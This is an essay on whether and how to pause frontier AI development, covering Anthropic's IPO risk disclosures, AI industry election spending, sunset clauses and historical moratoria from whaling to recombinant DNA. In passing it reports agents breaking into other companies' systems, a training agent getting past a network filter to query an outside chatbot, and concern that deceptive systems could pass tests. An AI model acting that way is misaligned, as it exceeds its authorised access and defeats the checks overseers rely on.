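Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), the company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses". The second warning shows that Anthropic doesn't expect its own caution to protect it from regulation. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that no insurer, and possibly not even the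 whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what management expects. Anthropic's account of its own plans is more useful. The company told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that lack similar ones. Thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

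Outside shareholders will have little say in that decision. A single special share gives the founders collectively 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could accept a slowdown that other shareholders disliked. Those shareholders could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Google and Amazon could lose more than most from a long pause, because they are Anthropic's suppliers and resellers as well as its shareholders.

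### Industry money in the 2026 elections

People and companies in the AI industry also spent heavily on the midterm elections, on both sides of the debate over regulation. The largest group opposed to strict rules was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its main opponent was Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name). One of Public First's committees, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

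| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lighter, national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which got Public First's spending figure from the group itself. Fundraising claims also call for caution. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million raised directly.

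Leading the Future helped defeat its main target, Bores, who had written New York's AI regulation law. Its high success rate in other races is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

When the industry did spend on competitive races, its candidates often lost. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that two committees spent a combined $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that Brockman had already backed out of giving a further $25 million in September. Democrats did well across the country, so Graham's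 defeat may have had little to do with AI. But Public First could point to the election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado.

The two groups disagreed mainly about whether Congress should pass a single national law that overrides state rules, not about a ban or a pause. In May, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future was backing candidates from both parties who opposed a patchwork of state regulation. Its donors spent $8 million to stop the author of a state law much milder than a ban or a pause, so they would presumably fight both, but the spending doesn't show which they would fight harder.

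It also shows only part of the donors' politics. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Some of that money may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Do companies want to slow down for safety or for advantage?

The July hacking incident is the best evidence that safety concerns motivate the support for pacing. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development, but he changed his tone after his company's agents broke into other companies' systems. The employee letter is also hard to explain as corporate strategy, because many signatories presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money if progress slowed.

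Sceptics answer that the companies have kept raising money to build stronger systems. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who observed that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety could fall behind. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in that race, which he called "the product of choices". Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi agrees that Anthropic has sometimes done this but says it has failed to at other times.

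The commercial explanation is that a slowdown agreed when Amodei published his essay could preserve Anthropic and OpenAI's lead. Alberto judged that the two companies were ahead of the field at the time. Outside evaluators would also be a heavier burden for a small competitor. Amodei also wanted tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. He acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the company they are supposed to restrain. Others read the essay as marketing for the share sale.

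But a company that depends on new models for most of its revenue takes a real risk by asking to release them more slowly. Musk and Hassabis also supported the call, although Alberto says their companies were behind. Commercial interest could also explain their support, since companies that are behind gain when the leaders slow down. But an explanation that covers both leaders and followers is too easy, and it still doesn't fit Zuckerberg, whose company was also behind and who saw no need for a general slowdown.

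The two motives would be easier to tell apart if a company had to slow down alone, or for long enough to lose its lead. Anthropic has so far declined to slow down alone and argues against slowing down for that long. This doesn't show which motive it has, because someone who cares only about safety could also refuse to slow down alone, for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. The motive matters less for predicting what companies will resist, since either one can lead them to accept a short slowdown that also binds their competitors.

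They may need government help even for that. Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Tegmark had likewise said that none of them can quit the race alone. Competition law can restrict agreements between rivals, and Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that applied to every American developer would solve much of this problem for a two-year pause, because no company would lose its place to a domestic rival. It would do far less to make a permanent ban acceptable, because they would all lose the profits from superintelligence.

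## Can anyone trust a pause to last, or to end?

Supporters of a temporary pause tend to doubt that it will last its full term, because companies will press for an early restart and Congress may let the rule lapse while the danger remains. Opponents tend to doubt that it will end, suspecting that anyone who wins a two-year halt will ask for another two years. Which side has more reason to worry depends on how the pause is set to end. If it has a sunset clause, it ends unless lawmakers extend it, so inaction favours opponents. Inaction favours supporters if the pause instead has an end condition, because it then usually continues until somebody certifies that developers have met the condition.

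### How sunset clauses work

Laws with expiry dates are older than the United States. In *Federalist* 26, Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may not fund an army for more than two years at a time, because he thought it would force members to reconsider the army regularly, in front of their constituents. When the First Congress debated import duties, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date the president or a single chamber could block repeal. Opponents of an AI pause could make the same argument against a pause with no expiry date.

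*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) separates the political effort of passing a law from the effort of keeping it. A temporary law is almost certainly easier to pass but harder to keep, because it needs a second vote. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to attack it in the second year, since they can save their money for the expiry date. But Gersen expects affected companies to fight a ten-year law early in its term as if it were permanent. A two-year AI pause might therefore meet little opposition until its second year, when opponents would fight hard against renewal.

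He thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks. After a frightening event, the public may overestimate a danger, and politicians can rarely refuse to act. An expiry date lets them respond at once and decide later, with better information, whether to make the law permanent.

Kysar disagrees in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). She points out that people also underestimate risks, particularly when the cost of prevention is immediate and the harm is distant. Lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Adding an expiry date to a rule that is already too weak makes matters worse. Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. An AI pause would arguably be both, so her objection applies to it less strongly than to the tax breaks she mainly discusses.

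Kysar also writes that as those tax breaks approach expiry, lobbyists collect fees for securing another year and legislators collect contributions from grateful businesses. One member of Congress, asked why such provisions weren't made permanent, said he would "lose all my friends". Temporary tax breaks often survive because organised businesses want them renewed, but the businesses most affected by an AI pause would want it to lapse. They would only need to prevent a vote, while the benefits of renewal would be spread across the whole public.

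A deadline also does not guarantee a serious review. Gersen found that Congress sometimes renews expiring laws after fierce debate and sometimes with hardly any. Congress extended a hiring tax credit, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little effect on whom employers hired.

The evidence that sunsets win votes is mixed. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), Underhill and Ayres had 1,639 US adults read a proposed law about drug overdoses or Medicaid. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no sunset, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation of the law. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but conservatives were no more willing to accept liberal ones. An earlier study of Congress, which Underhill and Ayres cite, suggested that bills with sunsets are more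 likely to pass. Both findings could be true, because legislators bargain over details that most voters ignore. If AI laws follow the same pattern, an expiry date would make liberals more willing to accept a pause they associate with Hawley, but would do little to win conservative support for one associated with Sanders.

### Preparing for the restart

A known restart date affects what companies do during a pause. Gersen notes that businesses may put off costly changes if they expect a law to lapse. An AI company expecting a pause to lapse would keep its research staff, take delivery of the chips it had ordered and prepare a training run to start on the first legal day.

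*Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), a summary of an online debate about pausing AI, describes a "compute overhang", in which hardware keeps improving during a pause, so AI may advance in one large jump afterwards instead of gradually. The price of computing power has historically halved every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half years, the same budget would buy about 1.7 times as much computation after a two-year pause and 16 times as much after a ten-year one. Better algorithms would make the jump larger, although a pause would presumably slow their development.

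Lawmakers could reduce the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the debate, expected this to be difficult in practice. She thought political pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up.

A pause might also have effects that outlast it. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can still influence behaviour after they expire, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. Companies might keep safety practices they adopted during a pause. Investors and researchers might also have moved to other fields, which would slow the restart.

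### The assault weapons ban, 1994–2004

The US ban on assault weapons lapsed even though a majority of senators had voted to extend it. Congress passed the ban in 1994 after several mass shootings (Axios, *Everything you need to know about a federal assault weapons ban*, 2022). It prohibited making, transferring or possessing certain semiautomatic weapons and magazines that held more than ten rounds, except those already lawfully owned.

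The sponsors of the 1994 assault weapons ban accepted a ten-year sunset to secure enough votes, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting's *The U.S. Once Had A Ban On Assault Weapons*. A separate bill containing the ban had passed the House that May by only 216 to 214. The larger crime bill that eventually included it passed in August by 235 to 195, as Good Morning America's *Understanding the 1994 assault weapons ban and why it ended* reports.

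The ban may have helped unseat some of the legislators its supporters needed to renew it. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and longtime member of the National Rifle Association, had tried to take the ban out of the bill but lost his seat that autumn anyway. Democrats came to believe that gun control was losing them votes, and this belief grew stronger after Al Gore lost the 2000 presidential election (Michigan Public, 2019).

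By 2004 members of Congress had introduced bills to extend the ban, expand it or make it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. On 2 March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the amended bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 to 8. President Bush had said he would sign an extension, but he did little to get one. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban expired on 13 September. Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that "the will of the American people is consistent with letting it expire", as The GW Hatchet's *Assault weapon ban expires* (2004) reported, though polls that year suggested that most Americans wanted to keep the ban.

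A permanent assault weapons ban would probably have survived 2004, because opponents would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and Bush's signature to repeal it. But Congress might not have passed the ban without the sunset clause. Congress has never restored the ban since it expired. The House passed a new version by 217 to 213 in July 2022, but the Senate did not take it up.

Loopholes also made the ban harder to defend. Manufacturers had made small changes to their guns and kept selling them. Kristen Rand of the Violence Policy Center, which campaigns for gun control, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that nothing of substance would change in the industry when the ban expired. AI companies could similarly design more efficient models that stayed below a legal limit on computing power, then say at renewal that the pause had achieved nothing.

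Renewal also depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary law lapsed. Oh (2015) argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that how acceptable certain key legislators find this policy decides whether Congress renews the law. In 2004 the permanent policy was no federal ban, which suited Republican leaders. Supporters of an AI pause could write a strict licensing system into permanent law, to take effect whenever the pause lapsed. Companies would then gain less from its expiry. But Congress would have to pass both measures at the start, which would remove much of the advantage of asking for something temporary.

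### The Iran nuclear deal

Critics of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used its expiry dates to attack it before anyone had signed it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The main limits had different terms:

| Provision | Approximate term |
|---|---|
| Cap on installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | 10 years |
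| Caps on the level of enrichment and the stockpile of enriched uranium | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date |

In March 2015 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned Congress that the main restrictions in the proposed Iran nuclear deal would expire in about a decade, leaving Iran free to build a much larger nuclear programme. Chuck Schumer, a leading Senate Democrat, later opposed the deal partly because Iran would only have to wait for the restrictions to end. President Obama partly agreed, saying in an interview that by years 13 to 15 Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for a bomb, might have shrunk almost to zero. He argued that the limits would still buy more than a decade and that inspectors would know far more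 about the programme by then.

Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal in the Senate won 58 of the 60 votes they needed to advance a resolution rejecting it. In January 2018 Donald Trump demanded that the deal's limits never expire. He withdrew the United States that May, calling the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, more than a decade before the caps on enrichment were due to end. Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, among other things, so permanent limits might not have saved the deal, but they would have deprived its critics of one of their simplest arguments.

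Another deadline forced a decision in 2025. The agreement let its members restore UN sanctions quickly, but that power was due to expire in October, so Britain, France and Germany started the process in late August.

The critics' argument applies fairly well to AI. Iran kept many of its centrifuges and all of its scientists' knowledge, just as a paused laboratory would keep its chips and staff. An opponent of superintelligence could say that a ten-year pause only delays the danger until a set date. Lawmakers could partly answer this objection by following the deal's varied terms, letting some limits on AI expire before others and keeping inspections longest. But critics could then cite each expiry date as an argument against the pause.

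### Who decides that superintelligence is safe?

A pause with an end condition doesn't need a fixed end date, but somebody has to decide when the condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement sets two conditions, broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, but doesn't specify who would judge either one.

National science academies or an international panel like the one that assesses climate research could judge whether the scientific condition had been met. Either would have to decide whose opinions count. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that would profit from a restart. Critics would accuse a panel without them of lacking expertise, and one with them of letting the industry certify itself. "Broad" is also vague. If 80% of a panel thought superintelligence safe and 20% thought it might kill everyone, people could reasonably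 disagree about whether that was a consensus.

The evidence would be difficult to judge. Researchers can test a medicine on volunteers before millions of people take it, but they could not test superintelligence without building it. Even then, a deceptive system might behave well throughout the test. A panel would therefore have to rely heavily on theory and on evidence from weaker systems.

Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a series of polls. If it meant polls, whoever wrote the questions could probably find either support for superintelligence or a lack of it. The AI Policy Institute's respondents backed or rejected nearly the same ban depending on the alternative they were offered. The statement also leaves open which public must agree. People in countries without AI companies would bear some of the risk but might have no vote.

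The company best prepared to restart would gain most from an announcement that developers had met both conditions. A government that feared a rival's secret programme would also want that announcement. Companies that had fallen behind, workers worried about their jobs and organisations that raise money to oppose AI might prefer a longer wait. A panel that wrongly refused to certify safety could correct itself the following year, but it might get no second chance after certifying a dangerous system, so a careful panel would have good reason to keep refusing.

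The statement also gives developers no guarantee that the prohibition will end. It says that governments should not lift the prohibition "before" the conditions exist, but it doesn't oblige them to lift it afterwards.

### What company pauses have shown

When a company pauses voluntarily, it decides when to stop and when to restart. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a rewritten safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

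The fear of losing the lead to a less careful rival is a serious argument for the change. But the new policy is weakest when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Anyone who relied on the old pledge also learned that the company could withdraw it without a vote or anyone else's consent. Anthropic has still paused some work since then. In August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

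OpenAI's first pause of that summer was short and ended much as planned. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

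The next pause came within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time it set no end date, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

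The August pause should partly reassure opponents who fear that pauses never end, because OpenAI restarted within weeks. It is less reassuring for supporters, because another agent escaped its limits about three weeks after the large run resumed. The September condition is stricter, and shelving a release is a commercial sacrifice. But the condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence, and the company has obvious reasons to become confident. These pauses were also too short, and covered too little of the industry, to show how companies would behave under a legal halt of several years.

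### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, argued the opposite in the 2023 debate that Alexander summarised. He put the chance at between 10% and 50% that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. They might do so openly, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build it. They might also extend a halt meant to be short, as Germany did after its three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011.

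Barnett thought a pause would naturally be extended if the law required proof of safety. He knew of no way to prove it, since an AI system might hide its intentions even under close inspection, and he doubted that anyone would find one within six months or perhaps even decades. Because of the compute overhang, the longer a pause lasted, the larger the jump in AI capabilities people would expect at the end, and the more frightening it would be to lift it. Workers who feared for their jobs might also defend the pause long after safety researchers were satisfied.

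He did not think that ordinary institutions could keep this up forever. He expected cheaper computing to let more people train dangerous systems, so that sustaining the halt for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. Alexander considered that fear silly, because the usual way international agreements fail is that governments don't sign or enforce them. He expected voters to abandon a ban once it interfered with their laptops. But he granted that people a century ago would have been surprised by how effectively California has stopped housing construction without a police state.

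David Manheim, who had proposed a pause lasting until governments set up a monitoring agency, was persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He didn't accept that a policy would last indefinitely once people agreed that it no longer mattered. His view is reasonable if people do agree, but they probably won't when the end condition is disputed.

A ten-year delay could cost investors most of the value of the delayed profits, so opponents may see little difference between a decade-long pause and a permanent ban. A company that expects a two-year pause to last ten years will therefore resist it much harder than its official length would suggest. Barnett's argument can affect how companies and their allies respond to a bill even if it is wrong.

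The fear that a pause would never end applies mainly to pauses that require proof before they can be lifted. A pause with a firm expiry date would end without any proof, which worries its supporters. One compromise would be to guarantee a vote on renewal. Gersen notes that in 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a general sunset law under which plans to reform government agencies would go straight to the floor of each chamber if committees failed to act within a year. An AI pause could similarly have a fixed term and a guaranteed vote on renewal, without a filibuster, shortly before it ended. Such a rule would have forced the House to vote on renewing the assault weapons ban in 2004. Opponents of a pause would know that it could continue only if a new majority wanted it. But Congress might not keep to the guarantee because, as Kysar points out, it enforces its own procedures and often sidesteps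 them when they are inconvenient.

### Does a permanent ban avoid the problem?

A permanent ban has no expiry date for companies to wait for and no promised end, so its supporters need only worry about repeal. If a pause lasts *T* years and lawmakers renew it each time with probability *q*, its average life is *T* / (1 − *q*). If lawmakers repeal a permanent ban with probability *p* each year, its average life is 1 / *p*. A ten-year pause with an even chance of renewal would therefore last 20 years on average, the same as a permanent ban with a 5% annual chance of repeal. A ban with a 2% annual chance of repeal would last 50 years on average, and a ten-year pause would need an 80% chance of renewal each time to match it.

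The averages don't show a difference in the early years. With a 5% annual chance of repeal, a permanent ban has about a 40% chance of being repealed within its first decade. A ten-year pause would last that decade unless Congress repealed it early. Gersen found that early repeal of short-term laws seems to be relatively rare, although Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 three years into its five-year term. If opponents attacked a ban much more fiercely because it was permanent, it could be less secure than a pause in the early years, when security mattered most. The chance of repeal would probably also rise over time as other countries advanced and computing became cheaper.

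Repeal could come at a worse moment than a scheduled expiry. Under a pause with an expiry date, researchers and regulators know years in advance when the decision on renewal is due, so they can prepare safety rules for a restart. Congress might repeal a permanent ban within weeks of learning that a rival was close to superintelligence, and companies would then restart in a hurry, with hardware that had kept improving during the ban.

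Opponents could also weaken a permanent ban without repealing it. Gersen points out that Congress approves about a third of federal spending one year at a time, which makes that spending similar to temporary legislation. If the agency enforcing the ban depended on annual funding, the ban's supporters would have to win a budget fight every year. Either chamber could refuse to fund inspectors, which would leave the ban in law with hardly anyone to enforce it.

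## Do temporary pauses turn into permanent bans?

Of eight well-known moratoria since the 1950s, three became bans, and a fourth, on commercial whaling, is still in force 36 years after the deadline for reviewing it. Scientists and officials ended two others once they had written safety rules. The remaining two were halts to nuclear testing. The Soviet Union broke one before a partial ban followed, and the other led to a treaty that has never entered into force. Pauses most often became permanent when people had another way to get what the halted activity provided, and when most of those with a vote had little to lose from a ban. Research done during a pause seldom decided the outcome.

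### Radioactive waste at sea

For decades several countries dropped drums of low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated equipment, into the ocean. The London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping at sea, banned the dumping of high-level waste but let governments issue permits for the rest. In February 1983 the Pacific states of Kiribati and Nauru asked the treaty's members to ban all radioactive dumping immediately. The Nordic countries preferred a ban from 1990. Neither proposal had the two-thirds support it needed, so Spain suggested suspending radioactive dumping until experts had reviewed its safety. The suspension needed only a simple majority and passed by 19 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions.

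The suspension was voluntary. In April a British minister told Parliament that "no such moratorium is in force", according to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates. Britain planned to dump 3,500 tonnes that summer, but the seamen's union refused to crew the ship and other transport unions supported it. By the end of August the government had dropped the plan.

The experts reported in 1985 that the Atlantic dump site posed very little risk to any individual. The pause had reached its stated end, and the evidence favoured the countries that wanted to resume dumping. But *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994), a history by two International Atomic Energy Agency staff members, notes that the review hadn't shown dumping to be harmless either. Members voted 25 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to extend the suspension without an end date while another panel studied the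 political, legal, economic and social questions. The text they adopted, *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea* from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that runs the treaty's meetings, also asked for studies of whether anyone could prove that dumping would "not harm human life", so countries that wanted to dump now had to prove that it was safe.

The new panel took seven years. Sjoblom and Linsley write that none of its technical evidence pointed to significant harm from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. In October 1993, Greenpeace caught Russia discharging 237,000 gallons of liquid waste into the Sea of Japan. A month later, members voted 37 to 0 for a permanent ban, with five abstentions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*. The United States had voted against the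 1985 extension and Japan had abstained, but both supported the ban.

Britain had asked for the right to opt out after 15 years. It wanted to keep the option of sinking the huge boilers from its oldest nuclear power stations, which would be much cheaper than cutting them up and burying them, according to *Sea dumping of radioactive waste banned* (Wilkie, 1993). The other members refused. A regional agreement already barred Britain from dumping for 15 years, so rejecting the wider ban would have made it unpopular for no immediate gain. Britain and China abstained but later joined the ban, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. Russia held out until 2005, when it became the last member to accept the ban, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

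Even the ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea includes a review. The IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993) requires members to complete a scientific study within 25 years and every 25 years after that. The ban continues whatever a study finds, unless members vote to change it.

The US Congress had already used a similar method in domestic law. In 1982 it imposed a two-year moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste. After that, each applicant would need a permit, which would fail unless Congress approved it within 30 days. The moratorium was temporary, but the rule that replaced it made dumping very unlikely.

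### Whaling

In 1972, a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. Similar proposals fell short of the required three-quarters majority in the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling, in 1972, 1973 and 1974. According to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*, many countries with no history of whaling joined from 1979 onwards. In July 1982 the commission approved a moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, one vote more than it needed.

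The 1982 proposal had no end date, so it went further than the ten-year proposal that had failed. It passed because the IWC's membership had changed. *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter", and committed the IWC to assessing the effects on whale stocks and considering other limits by 1990 at the latest. In *The 'moratorium'*, the IWC calls the decision a "pause" and attributes it partly to scientific uncertainty and partly to disagreement over whether whaling was acceptable at all.

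The uncertainty shrank, and the commission's scientists developed a formula for setting cautious catch limits from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 because the commission kept declining to adopt the formula. The commission accepted it the following year but refused to use it until members agreed on inspection and enforcement, which they never did. Some governments opposed killing whales under any formula, and because new catch limits need three-quarters of the vote, a minority could keep the limit at zero.

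Seven countries voted against the whaling moratorium, and Norway and Japan were among those that lodged formal objections, although WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) claims that every whaling nation agreed to it. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, Iceland in 2006 and Japan in 2019, after leaving the International Whaling Commission. The moratorium still remains the rule for members. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution in October 2026 to reopen the way to commercial whaling, but it was dropped on the last day of the meeting. At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters it needed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. The voting rule protects existing policy, whether that policy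 restricts whaling or allows it.

Falling demand made the whaling moratorium easier to keep. Whaling was fast becoming unprofitable by the early 1980s, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Japanese consumption of whale meat fell from about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000 tons now, according to WAMC. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because demand was weak, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Iceland's government plans a bill that could permanently end whaling in Icelandic waters.

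### Fracking in New York

Fracking releases natural gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. In July 2008 New York's governor, David Paterson, ordered the state's environmental agency to review large-scale fracking. The agency would issue no permits until it finished, so the review worked as a moratorium. Its main supporters were residents worried about drinking water, but many landowners wanted the income from drilling.

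New York's moratorium on fracking nearly ended in 2011, when the state's environmental agency proposed allowing fracking outside sensitive areas such as the watersheds that supply New York City and Syracuse. Opposition grew, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration asked the state health department for its own review. In December 2014 the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, said he could not recommend fracking because the evidence left too much uncertainty about its risks. The environmental agency formally prohibited large-scale fracking in June 2015, and legislators wrote the ban into law in 2020.

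Zucker's review concluded that nobody had shown fracking to be safe enough, though it did not establish how much harm fracking would do in New York. That conclusion was enough to block drilling because drillers could not start without permits. The benchmark American gas price had also fallen, from more than $12 per million British thermal units in June 2008 to about $3.50 in December 2014, partly because other states were fracking. New Yorkers could refuse to drill and still buy cheap gas from Pennsylvania.

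### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany's three-month moratorium began in March 2011, days after an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent law that had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors, and her government ordered the seven oldest to shut down during a safety review. An eighth was already out of service.

Two panels reported in May. The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of technical advisers, found no reason to close every plant immediately but judged some older ones poorly protected against aircraft crashes. An ethics commission of scientists, clergy and public figures recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Merkel's government took the ethics commission's advice, and on 30 June the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close the remaining plants in stages by 2022. The eight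 reactors already shut never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023.

German politicians had a nuclear phase-out policy almost ready, because an earlier government had legislated for one in 2002 and Merkel had weakened that law only months before Fukushima. During the moratorium, her party also lost control of Baden-Württemberg, one of its strongholds, in an election that gave Germany its first Green state premier. The reactors were still profitable, and the government later agreed to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. But Germany could replace their electricity with coal, gas, renewables and imports.

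### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing viruses might escape from a laboratory. The pause would last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to prevent the spread of such organisms.

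In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off-limits for the time being. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared.

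The scientists who asked for this pause expected to resume their own research. They wrote the rules under which it restarted, and much of the subject could not be studied any other way. Outsiders had little success in prolonging the pause. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a local moratorium on the riskier experiments in 1976 but allowed them the next year under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research and passed none.

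### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries regulators makes viruses more dangerous or transmissible to study how they might cause a pandemic. After two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012. It ended after a year, so a pause can last several times longer than planned without becoming permanent.

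A series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 renewed the concern. That October the Obama administration stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious through the air among mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Consultants assessed the risks and benefits at length, and a federal advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. Meanwhile, the NIH exempted some projects. In December 2017 it lifted the pause, and a government panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals before they received funding.

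The consultants had found that some experiments could, in the worst case, start a pandemic. Officials accepted that risk because they thought that review could manage it and that the research might help with vaccines and surveillance. Critics argued that safer methods could answer many of the same questions. Critics raised this argument again after Covid-19, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote another policy.

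### Nuclear testing

In 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. President Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for one year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, and to renew the halt each year if the talks made progress. Britain joined. The Soviet Union had resumed testing, but stopped again in early November.

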